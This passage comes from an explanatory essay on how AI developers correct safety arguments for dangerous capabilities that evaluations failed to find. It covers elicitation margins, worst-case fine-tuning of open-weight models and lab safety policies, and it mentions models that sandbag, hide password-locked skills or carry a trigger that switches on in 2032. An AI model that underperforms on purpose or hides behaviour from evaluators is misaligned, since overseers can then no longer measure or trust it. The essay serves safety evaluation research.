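where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once in n inputs. If 10,000 random inputs have followed 300 different paths, 20 of them only once, the chance that the next input will follow a new path is about 20 in 10,000, or 0.2 per cent. The reason is that if the tester removed one of the inputs at random and then ran it last, it would reveal a new path 0.2 per cent of the time. If a hidden bug lies on a path that no test has taken, the next input can't be more likely to trigger the bug than to follow a new path.

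The formula assumes independent inputs from a fixed distribution. A guided fuzzer breaks that assumption because it keeps the inputs that reached new code and makes variations of them. Suppose a program rejects every file that lacks the right header. The fuzzer may repeat the few paths that lead to rejection until no path has been seen only once and the estimate falls to zero. Then one variation gets the header right, and by building on it the fuzzer reaches a large part of the program that it had never run before.

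In Böhme's example, this bias was obvious early in a 48-hour run and shrank as the fuzzer made fewer discoveries. But a slowdown can also mean that the fuzzer is stuck at another such check. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests borrowing a correction from ecology. Ecologists who find a rare plant often search the neighbouring plots too, which inflates their count. To correct for this, they give less weight to finds that were more likely to enter the sample. This method, which is closely related to importance sampling, would be hard to apply to AI red-teaming because nobody knows how likely a person or an attacker model was to produce a particular prompt.

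The same paper points out that testers, unlike ecologists, can compare a prediction with what the rest of the run finds. Halfway through a campaign, a red team could forecast how many new kinds of jailbreak it will discover, then count them at the end. That would test the forecast for the team's own methods, but not for an attacker who uses a method the team never tried.

### A failure that gives no warning

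In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests that contain no sign of that year might produce no near misses, so the ten riskiest queries would show no relevant trend, and repeating them would not help. Hilton argues that examining the model's internals is more promising than testing its outputs, though methods that extrapolate from ordinary activations could still miss a mechanism that ordinary inputs never switch on.

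Fine-tuning recovered the hidden skills of the password-locked models, but those evaluators knew which skills to look for. An evaluator who does not know what a model will do in 2032 has no obvious examples to train it on, and training it on other tasks may miss the behaviour, as happened with Oak.

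## How should a safety argument correct for what was not found?

In an inability argument, a developer who has searched a model for a dangerous capability and found nothing uses that result as a reason to release the model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a version in which the developer lists dangerous capabilities and presents evidence that the model has none of them. Developers can make several corrections for weak searching, each addressing a different way that a search can miss a capability.

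### The premises of an inability argument

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument about hacking. In its example, the developer wants to show that the model could not help a person without technical skills to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The table simplifies the argument's premises.

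| Premise | Evidence for it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified the relevant threats | Risk analysis by outside experts | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
| The test tasks are good stand-ins for a real attack | Experiments and expert opinion | The developer picks tasks that the model does badly on |
| The pass mark separates useless help from useful help | Scores of people with different levels of skill | Volunteers try less hard than real attackers |
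| The model scored below the pass mark | Test results and independent review | Mistakes in running or reading the test |
| The evaluators brought out as much capability as the threat requires | Records of the elicitation, including fine-tuning | Weak elicitation, or sandbagging |
| The developer will notice new kinds of attack and respond | Monitoring, and a plan for taking the model offline | Harm arrives before the response |

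If the premise about elicitation is false, a low test score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, and the argument gives no reason to think that the model lacks the capability. Goemans and colleagues divide the possible elicitation failures into sandbagging by the model and ordinary lack of effort or skill by the evaluators. They assume, without evidence, that these two categories cover every failure.

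The most demanding standard that Goemans and colleagues describe requires evaluators to keep improving the prompts, software and fine-tuning until the gains diminish, and to stop only when no known method would predictably add much. Evaluators can document that effort, but they can't document methods that nobody has published or invented. To allow for those methods, and for attackers who have better training data than the evaluators, Goemans and colleagues rely on a conservative pass mark, so the safety margin has to be large enough to cover both.

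They also point out that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and suggest attaching probabilities instead. If the six premises in the table were independent and each had a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only 74 per cent. If the elicitation premise had a 50 per cent chance and the other five stayed at 95, the figure would fall to 39 per cent, and even certainty about the other five would raise it only to 50.

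### Attackers and new situations

How to correct the elicitation premise depends on what might bring out the capability that elicitation missed. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. *Human-bounding elicitation* estimates the most that a hostile person could get from the model by prompting it, adding tools or retraining it. *Generalisation-bounding elicitation* estimates the most that the model might do if something it encounters after release triggers dangerous behaviour.

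A thief who fine-tunes stolen weights to write malware is an example of the first problem, which evaluators can hope to solve by being better at elicitation than the thief. Hilton's imagined model that changes its behaviour in 2032 is an example of the second. Here evaluators have no opponent to outdo, so they would have to reproduce the situation that triggers the behaviour, or bring out the behaviour without it.

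Barnett and Thiergart make a similar distinction. For misuse, evaluators need to consider only what people can get out of the model, but a misaligned model acting on its own might use abilities that no evaluator managed to bring out. A safety argument that covers misuse therefore shows little about the danger from misalignment, even if it uses the same test scores.

### How large a safety margin?

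The most common correction is to require a score well below the danger threshold. METR (2024) proposed an example protocol for testing whether models can act dangerously on their own. In it, evaluators measure a model's score, adjust it upwards for what further elicitation or training might add, and compare the result with the threshold. The adjustment depends on the decision; for example, a developer about to publish a model's weights has to allow for all the fine-tuning that others might do.

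Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 8 hours and a model's measured horizon is 2 hours, so the model passes with a fourfold margin. But when AISI raised the token budget, its estimate for the leading models rose from about 2 hours to about 14. If the model in the example is one of those leading models, it is well over the threshold, and it passed because the evaluators stopped it too early.

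Let h be the measured horizon, T the threshold and m the multiplier that the developer applies to allow for weak elicitation. The model passes if

m × h < T.

To cover the gap in this case, m must be at least 14/2, or 7. Only models with a measured horizon below about 69 minutes would then pass. A multiplier of 5 would also have stopped this model, since 5 × 2 is 10. But it would have passed a model that measured 1.5 hours, whose actual horizon would be 10.5 hours if it had the same sevenfold gap.

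The figure of 7 comes from one comparison between two budgets, and there is no reason to treat it as a general constant. A larger budget raised GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon by a factor of 3.4, while extra tokens added almost nothing on the medical benchmark. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain and is not an upper limit, since better tools or fine-tuning might raise the horizon further.

Whether a multiplier makes sense also depends on the unit. Barnett and Thiergart cite a hacking benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of one type of software flaw. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. The rise from 5 to 71 per cent is a factor of about 14, but multiplying a score of 10 per cent by 14 gives 140 per cent, an impossible score. A model that refuses every question scores zero, and multiplying zero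 can't show what it would have answered.

A formal model by Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, helps to explain why the right margin varies. They place dangers on a single scale and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of how dangerous a model is. They assume that a test can miss a danger but cannot detect one that isn't there, so the estimate is never too high. If r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u, a model at level y triggers an alarm for threshold y* with probability

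1 − exp( −∫ r(u) du ), with the integral running from y* to y.

Suppose the sensitivity is 0.5 per unit everywhere. A model 2 units past the threshold sets off the alarm 63 per cent of the time, and a model 6 units past it does so 95 per cent of the time. On average, the estimate falls about 2 units short of the truth. If nobody has built tests for the highest levels, the shortfall grows by one unit for every unit of progress, so a margin that was large enough for one generation of models will be too small for a later one. An evaluator needs to know the sensitivity of the tests to choose a margin, and Bova and colleagues concede that this is usually hard to measure.

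METR offered one threshold, which it called very conservative. If a model's horizon measured below 1 hour, METR thought it unlikely that releasing the model, or training one with up to four times as much effective compute, would carry more than a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe. METR calculated this horizon by adding up success rates across tasks of increasing length, so it differs from the 50 per cent horizon. METR did not feel able to defend any other rule for matching precautions to scores.

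### Searching as well as the attacker

A developer can run a stronger search instead of guessing how much a weak one missed. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations can, in principle, assess misuse if evaluators are better than attackers at finding and exploiting dangerous capabilities. They think it extremely likely that current evaluations don't meet this condition.

The amount of elicitation required depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues consider limited elicitation sufficient for a threat from unsophisticated people, but a state might have a private database of software flaws to use as training data. The number of attackers matters too. In Nasr and colleagues' comparison, the human attackers together broke every scenario, but no individual broke them all. A red team that matches the best individual may therefore miss what a crowd would find.

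Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a target of this kind. Once its models can automate research, Anthropic plans to make its internal red team better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. This standard is demanding and Anthropic can check it, but professional criminals and intelligence agencies may not take part in bug bounties.

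Evaluators can compensate for being fewer than attackers if they have access that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it. Unlearning experiments by Che and colleagues showed how much this access can matter. But the advantage lasts only until the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart therefore argue that a safety case that depends on this advantage also depends on the developer's security against theft.

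Outside evaluators often have much less access than the developer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk |
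| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

By these criteria, outside evaluators whose results support an inability argument should have AL3 access, because the decision to release the model depends on what they fail to find. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators with this much access could leak company secrets or misuse the model, but think technical and legal safeguards can probably manage these risks.

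Some improvements don't require giving outside evaluators the weights. A developer can let them query a version of the model that doesn't refuse, so that they don't mistake a refusal for inability. It can also give them more time, because an adaptive search takes longer than running a fixed test set. The evaluators have to study the failures and try again. AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

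### Fine-tuning for the worst case

Anyone can retrain a model with public weights, so testing only the released version leaves out the most obvious attack. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the assumed attacker as a technically skilled group with a computing budget of several million dollars, able to retrain the model extensively but not to build one like it from scratch.

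The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which reduced refusals to almost zero. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from specialist datasets, some of which a novice could not have assembled. On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained model beat the experts' baseline of about 20 per cent, but it still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

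The results for hacking were very different. After the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, its score on professional-level challenges rose by no more than chance could explain. Without hints, it never succeeded in the simulated networks. Training on successful examples, or letting the model choose among several actions at each step, added no more than four percentage points.

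OpenAI compared the retrained model with o3, a model it had already judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. In hacking, it did no better than o3. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025), and OpenAI released the weights.

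This is much stronger evidence than a refusal rate, because the researchers used OpenAI's own training methods and specified what kind of attacker they were imitating. But it still depends on an earlier search, because if OpenAI had underestimated o3, comparing gpt-oss with o3 would carry over the same mistake.

The hacking result may also be less final than it looks. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as mishandling tools, wasting time and giving up too soon. In its guidelines on elicitation, METR calls a failure *spurious* if a small amount of training or better software would fix it on almost any task. One of its examples is giving up with plenty of tokens left. METR wants evaluators to fix such failures, or count the runs as successes, before reporting a score. Some of the gpt-oss failures might have been spurious, although the model had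 already received a lot of training as an agent.

Wallace and colleagues list other reasons they may have underestimated what the model can do. Their training data was small and left out some skills, their scaffolding was simple, and an attacker could restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also warn against judging every release only by how much it adds to what is already public, because a series of models that each add a little could together reach a dangerous level.

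Worst-case fine-tuning mainly shows what people could do with a model. It can also show what a new situation might bring out in it, but only if the evaluators train on the right task, which the blue team in the sandbagging game failed to do with Oak.

### Curves, stopping rules and repeated tests

With a capability curve, the developer in the example with the 8-hour threshold could have foreseen that a larger budget might take the model past it. AISI's two budgets were 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. If each doubling of the budget had multiplied the horizon by the same factor, that factor would have been about 1.6. A test at 5 million tokens would then have shown a horizon of about 3.1 hours, and the curve would have crossed 8 hours at around 21 million. A developer who reported the results at 2.5 million and 5 million tokens would have had to explain why the curve should flatten before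 reaching the threshold.

Even with a curve, testing has to stop somewhere, so the report should also state the stopping rule. METR's protocol sets the budget at no less than twice the cost of paying a person to do the task. For an expert who charges $100 an hour, that is at least $1,600 for an 8-hour task. AISI's runs with Irregular cost about $10 on average, so by METR's rule, even a limit of 50 million tokens may have been far too small for the longest tasks.

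For elicitation, METR suggests that evaluators work on practice tasks until they have fixed all the spurious failures and dealt with every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, dealing with the five most important of these other types is enough. The evaluators then run the real test and explain every remaining failure. Another team can read the transcripts and check the explanations. METR describes these rules as reasoned guesses, which it had not yet tried in a full evaluation.

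Choosing when to stop testing can bias the result. METR's protocol lets an evaluator repeat the tests until the 95 per cent confidence interval lies wholly below the threshold, but requires a correction for stopping early. Suppose a model's true score is exactly at the threshold. A single check would wrongly place it below the threshold about 2.5 per cent of the time. If the evaluator checks after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as the model passes, the risk of this error rises to about 7 per cent.

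Methods also keep improving after the test. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that in older safety-critical industries, engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. Goemans and colleagues likewise want developers to commit in advance to revising the argument when new risks appear, and to have a procedure for withdrawing the model quickly. They note that a company has strong incentives not to use that procedure. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so the original margin has to cover every later improvement in methods.

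Repeated tests can also show whether past margins were large enough. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that their margin is sufficient. Ideally, another team would then try to do better, and someone would later compare the projected performance with what the model turned out to be capable of. Enough of these comparisons would give evaluators a basis for setting margins, at least for similar models and tasks. METR also suggests trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model.

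### From "cannot" to "would cost this much"

A developer can make the more modest claim that a model would need many attempts to succeed, rather than claiming that it cannot. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the hacking results and estimated that their model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional ones. They think a well-funded group could make that many attempts when looking for flaws in a copy of some public software, but an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not. The estimate therefore supports a safety argument only for the attack on a live network.

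A claim about cost is easier to test than a claim about inability, because one cheaper attack refutes it. Anyone can also compare the stated effort behind the result with an attacker's resources. But as with FAR.AI's cost estimates, a failed attack does not rule out a cheaper one, and a cost measured one year may be far too high an estimate for the next.

The other alternative is to assume that the model has the capability and rely on safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in hacking and in biological and chemical risk, and describes the safeguards OpenAI added before release. A month later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model. Doubt about elicitation weakens the case for release when that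 case rests on an inability argument, whereas here doubt was enough for OpenAI to issue a warning.

This approach makes it less important to measure the capability exactly, but the safeguards need testing too. If the safeguard is a filter or a model's training to refuse, the safety argument depends on a search for jailbreaks, which can miss things for the same reasons. Restrictions on what a model can access are less vulnerable to this problem. A model without access to a system cannot damage it directly, whatever abilities the evaluators overlooked, unless it can break through the restriction. Anthropic's policy mentions compartmentalisation and code review as ways to limit sabotage by AI systems inside a company.

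### What the rules require

According to Charnock and colleagues, companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. The Code does not specify what these standards mean in practice, but Charnock and colleagues believe that their three levels correspond to them, in that order. The open wording lets the requirement rise as methods improve, but it also means that if the usual practice is weak, a company can meet the lowest standard with a weak search.

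Anthropic has moved away from fixed margins. Its first policy, from 2023, included a safety buffer based on a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic (2026) reports that, in a review the next year, it could not predict with confidence, using its techniques, whether the buffer was large enough in one area. It also found that some evaluations had left out basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It judged the risk from both problems to be small, and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold.

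Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, relies on broader arguments. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It promises a Risk Report every three to six months, with evidence about capabilities and "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, but the main text sets no minimum standard for elicitation. This version requires an outside review if the report covers models that can automate AI research and has significant redactions, or if the trust that helps oversee the company requests one. Anthropic was already finding it harder to rule out dangerous capabilities before this version. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that such judgements were more subjective than it would like.

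OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company applied to both GPT-5.6 and Astra, treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, according to a quotation in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI plans to combine frequent, lighter tests with occasional deeper ones. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, as Barnett and Thiergart describe it, depended on a buffer between early warning signs and dangerous capabilities. They object that the buffer may be smaller than expected, or that the warning signs and the dangerous capabilities may appear at once, for instance when a better elicitation method improves performance on everything.

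### How much is left to find?

Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on a model's capabilities. Their opponents answer that once a developer has trained a model well, outsiders find little more. The best evidence for this is METR's GPT-4 experiment, in which OpenAI's post-training improved performance far more than METR's improvements did. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* makes the same case with a newer model. Claude 4 Opus, the commenter notes, scored 67 per cent on a software benchmark with only a basic tool for running commands, compared with 74 per cent for a better setup.

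But even METR (2024) expected substantial room for improvement. Its tasks were not mainly about dangerous skills, and METR pointed out that there might be more left to find in skills further from what OpenAI had trained for. The gpt-oss results fit that suggestion. The model already had extensive training as an agent, and further training for hacking added little. In biology, where OpenAI had trained the model to refuse, reversing that training and improving its browsing added a great deal. The argument that little remains is therefore strongest for skills that a developer has worked hard to improve, such as programming, and weakest for those it has tried to suppress, which are often the ones that a safety case is about.

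Barnett and Thiergart are right that no finite set of tests can exclude every future method, but a developer may not need that guarantee to make a decision about misuse. It needs good evidence that a particular kind of attacker, with a stated budget and today's methods, would fail, and a plan for testing again. This is achievable for a hosted model and a weak attacker, but much harder for published weights or a hostile state. The comparison with attackers does not apply to a misaligned model.

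A safety argument can also overcorrect. If a sevenfold multiplier became a general rule, it would block many models that a larger token budget would barely improve. A worst-case search can also supply the capability it appears to find, so a high score should count against a model only after evaluators have applied the controls against answer-forcing. In Anthropic's view, if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but the problem it describes is real.

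How cautious to be depends on what is at stake. If p is the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, H the expected harm from releasing such a model without extra safeguards, and C the cost of adding them, then the safeguards are worth their cost when

p × H > C.

A 0.1 per cent chance of harm is enough to justify the safeguards if the harm would be a thousand times their cost, but the chance would have to be 50 per cent if the harm were only twice their cost. The same failed search can therefore be good enough evidence for one decision but not for another.

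A developer whose model fails the margin does not have to give up on the release. METR recommends setting a cautious threshold for the first evaluation and, if the result is worrying, pausing to test more thoroughly before taking expensive precautions against a risk that may not exist. This limits the expense of a false alarm. However, METR warns that developers under pressure to release could design the new tests to produce the answer they want, so it calls for independent experts to scrutinise those tests.
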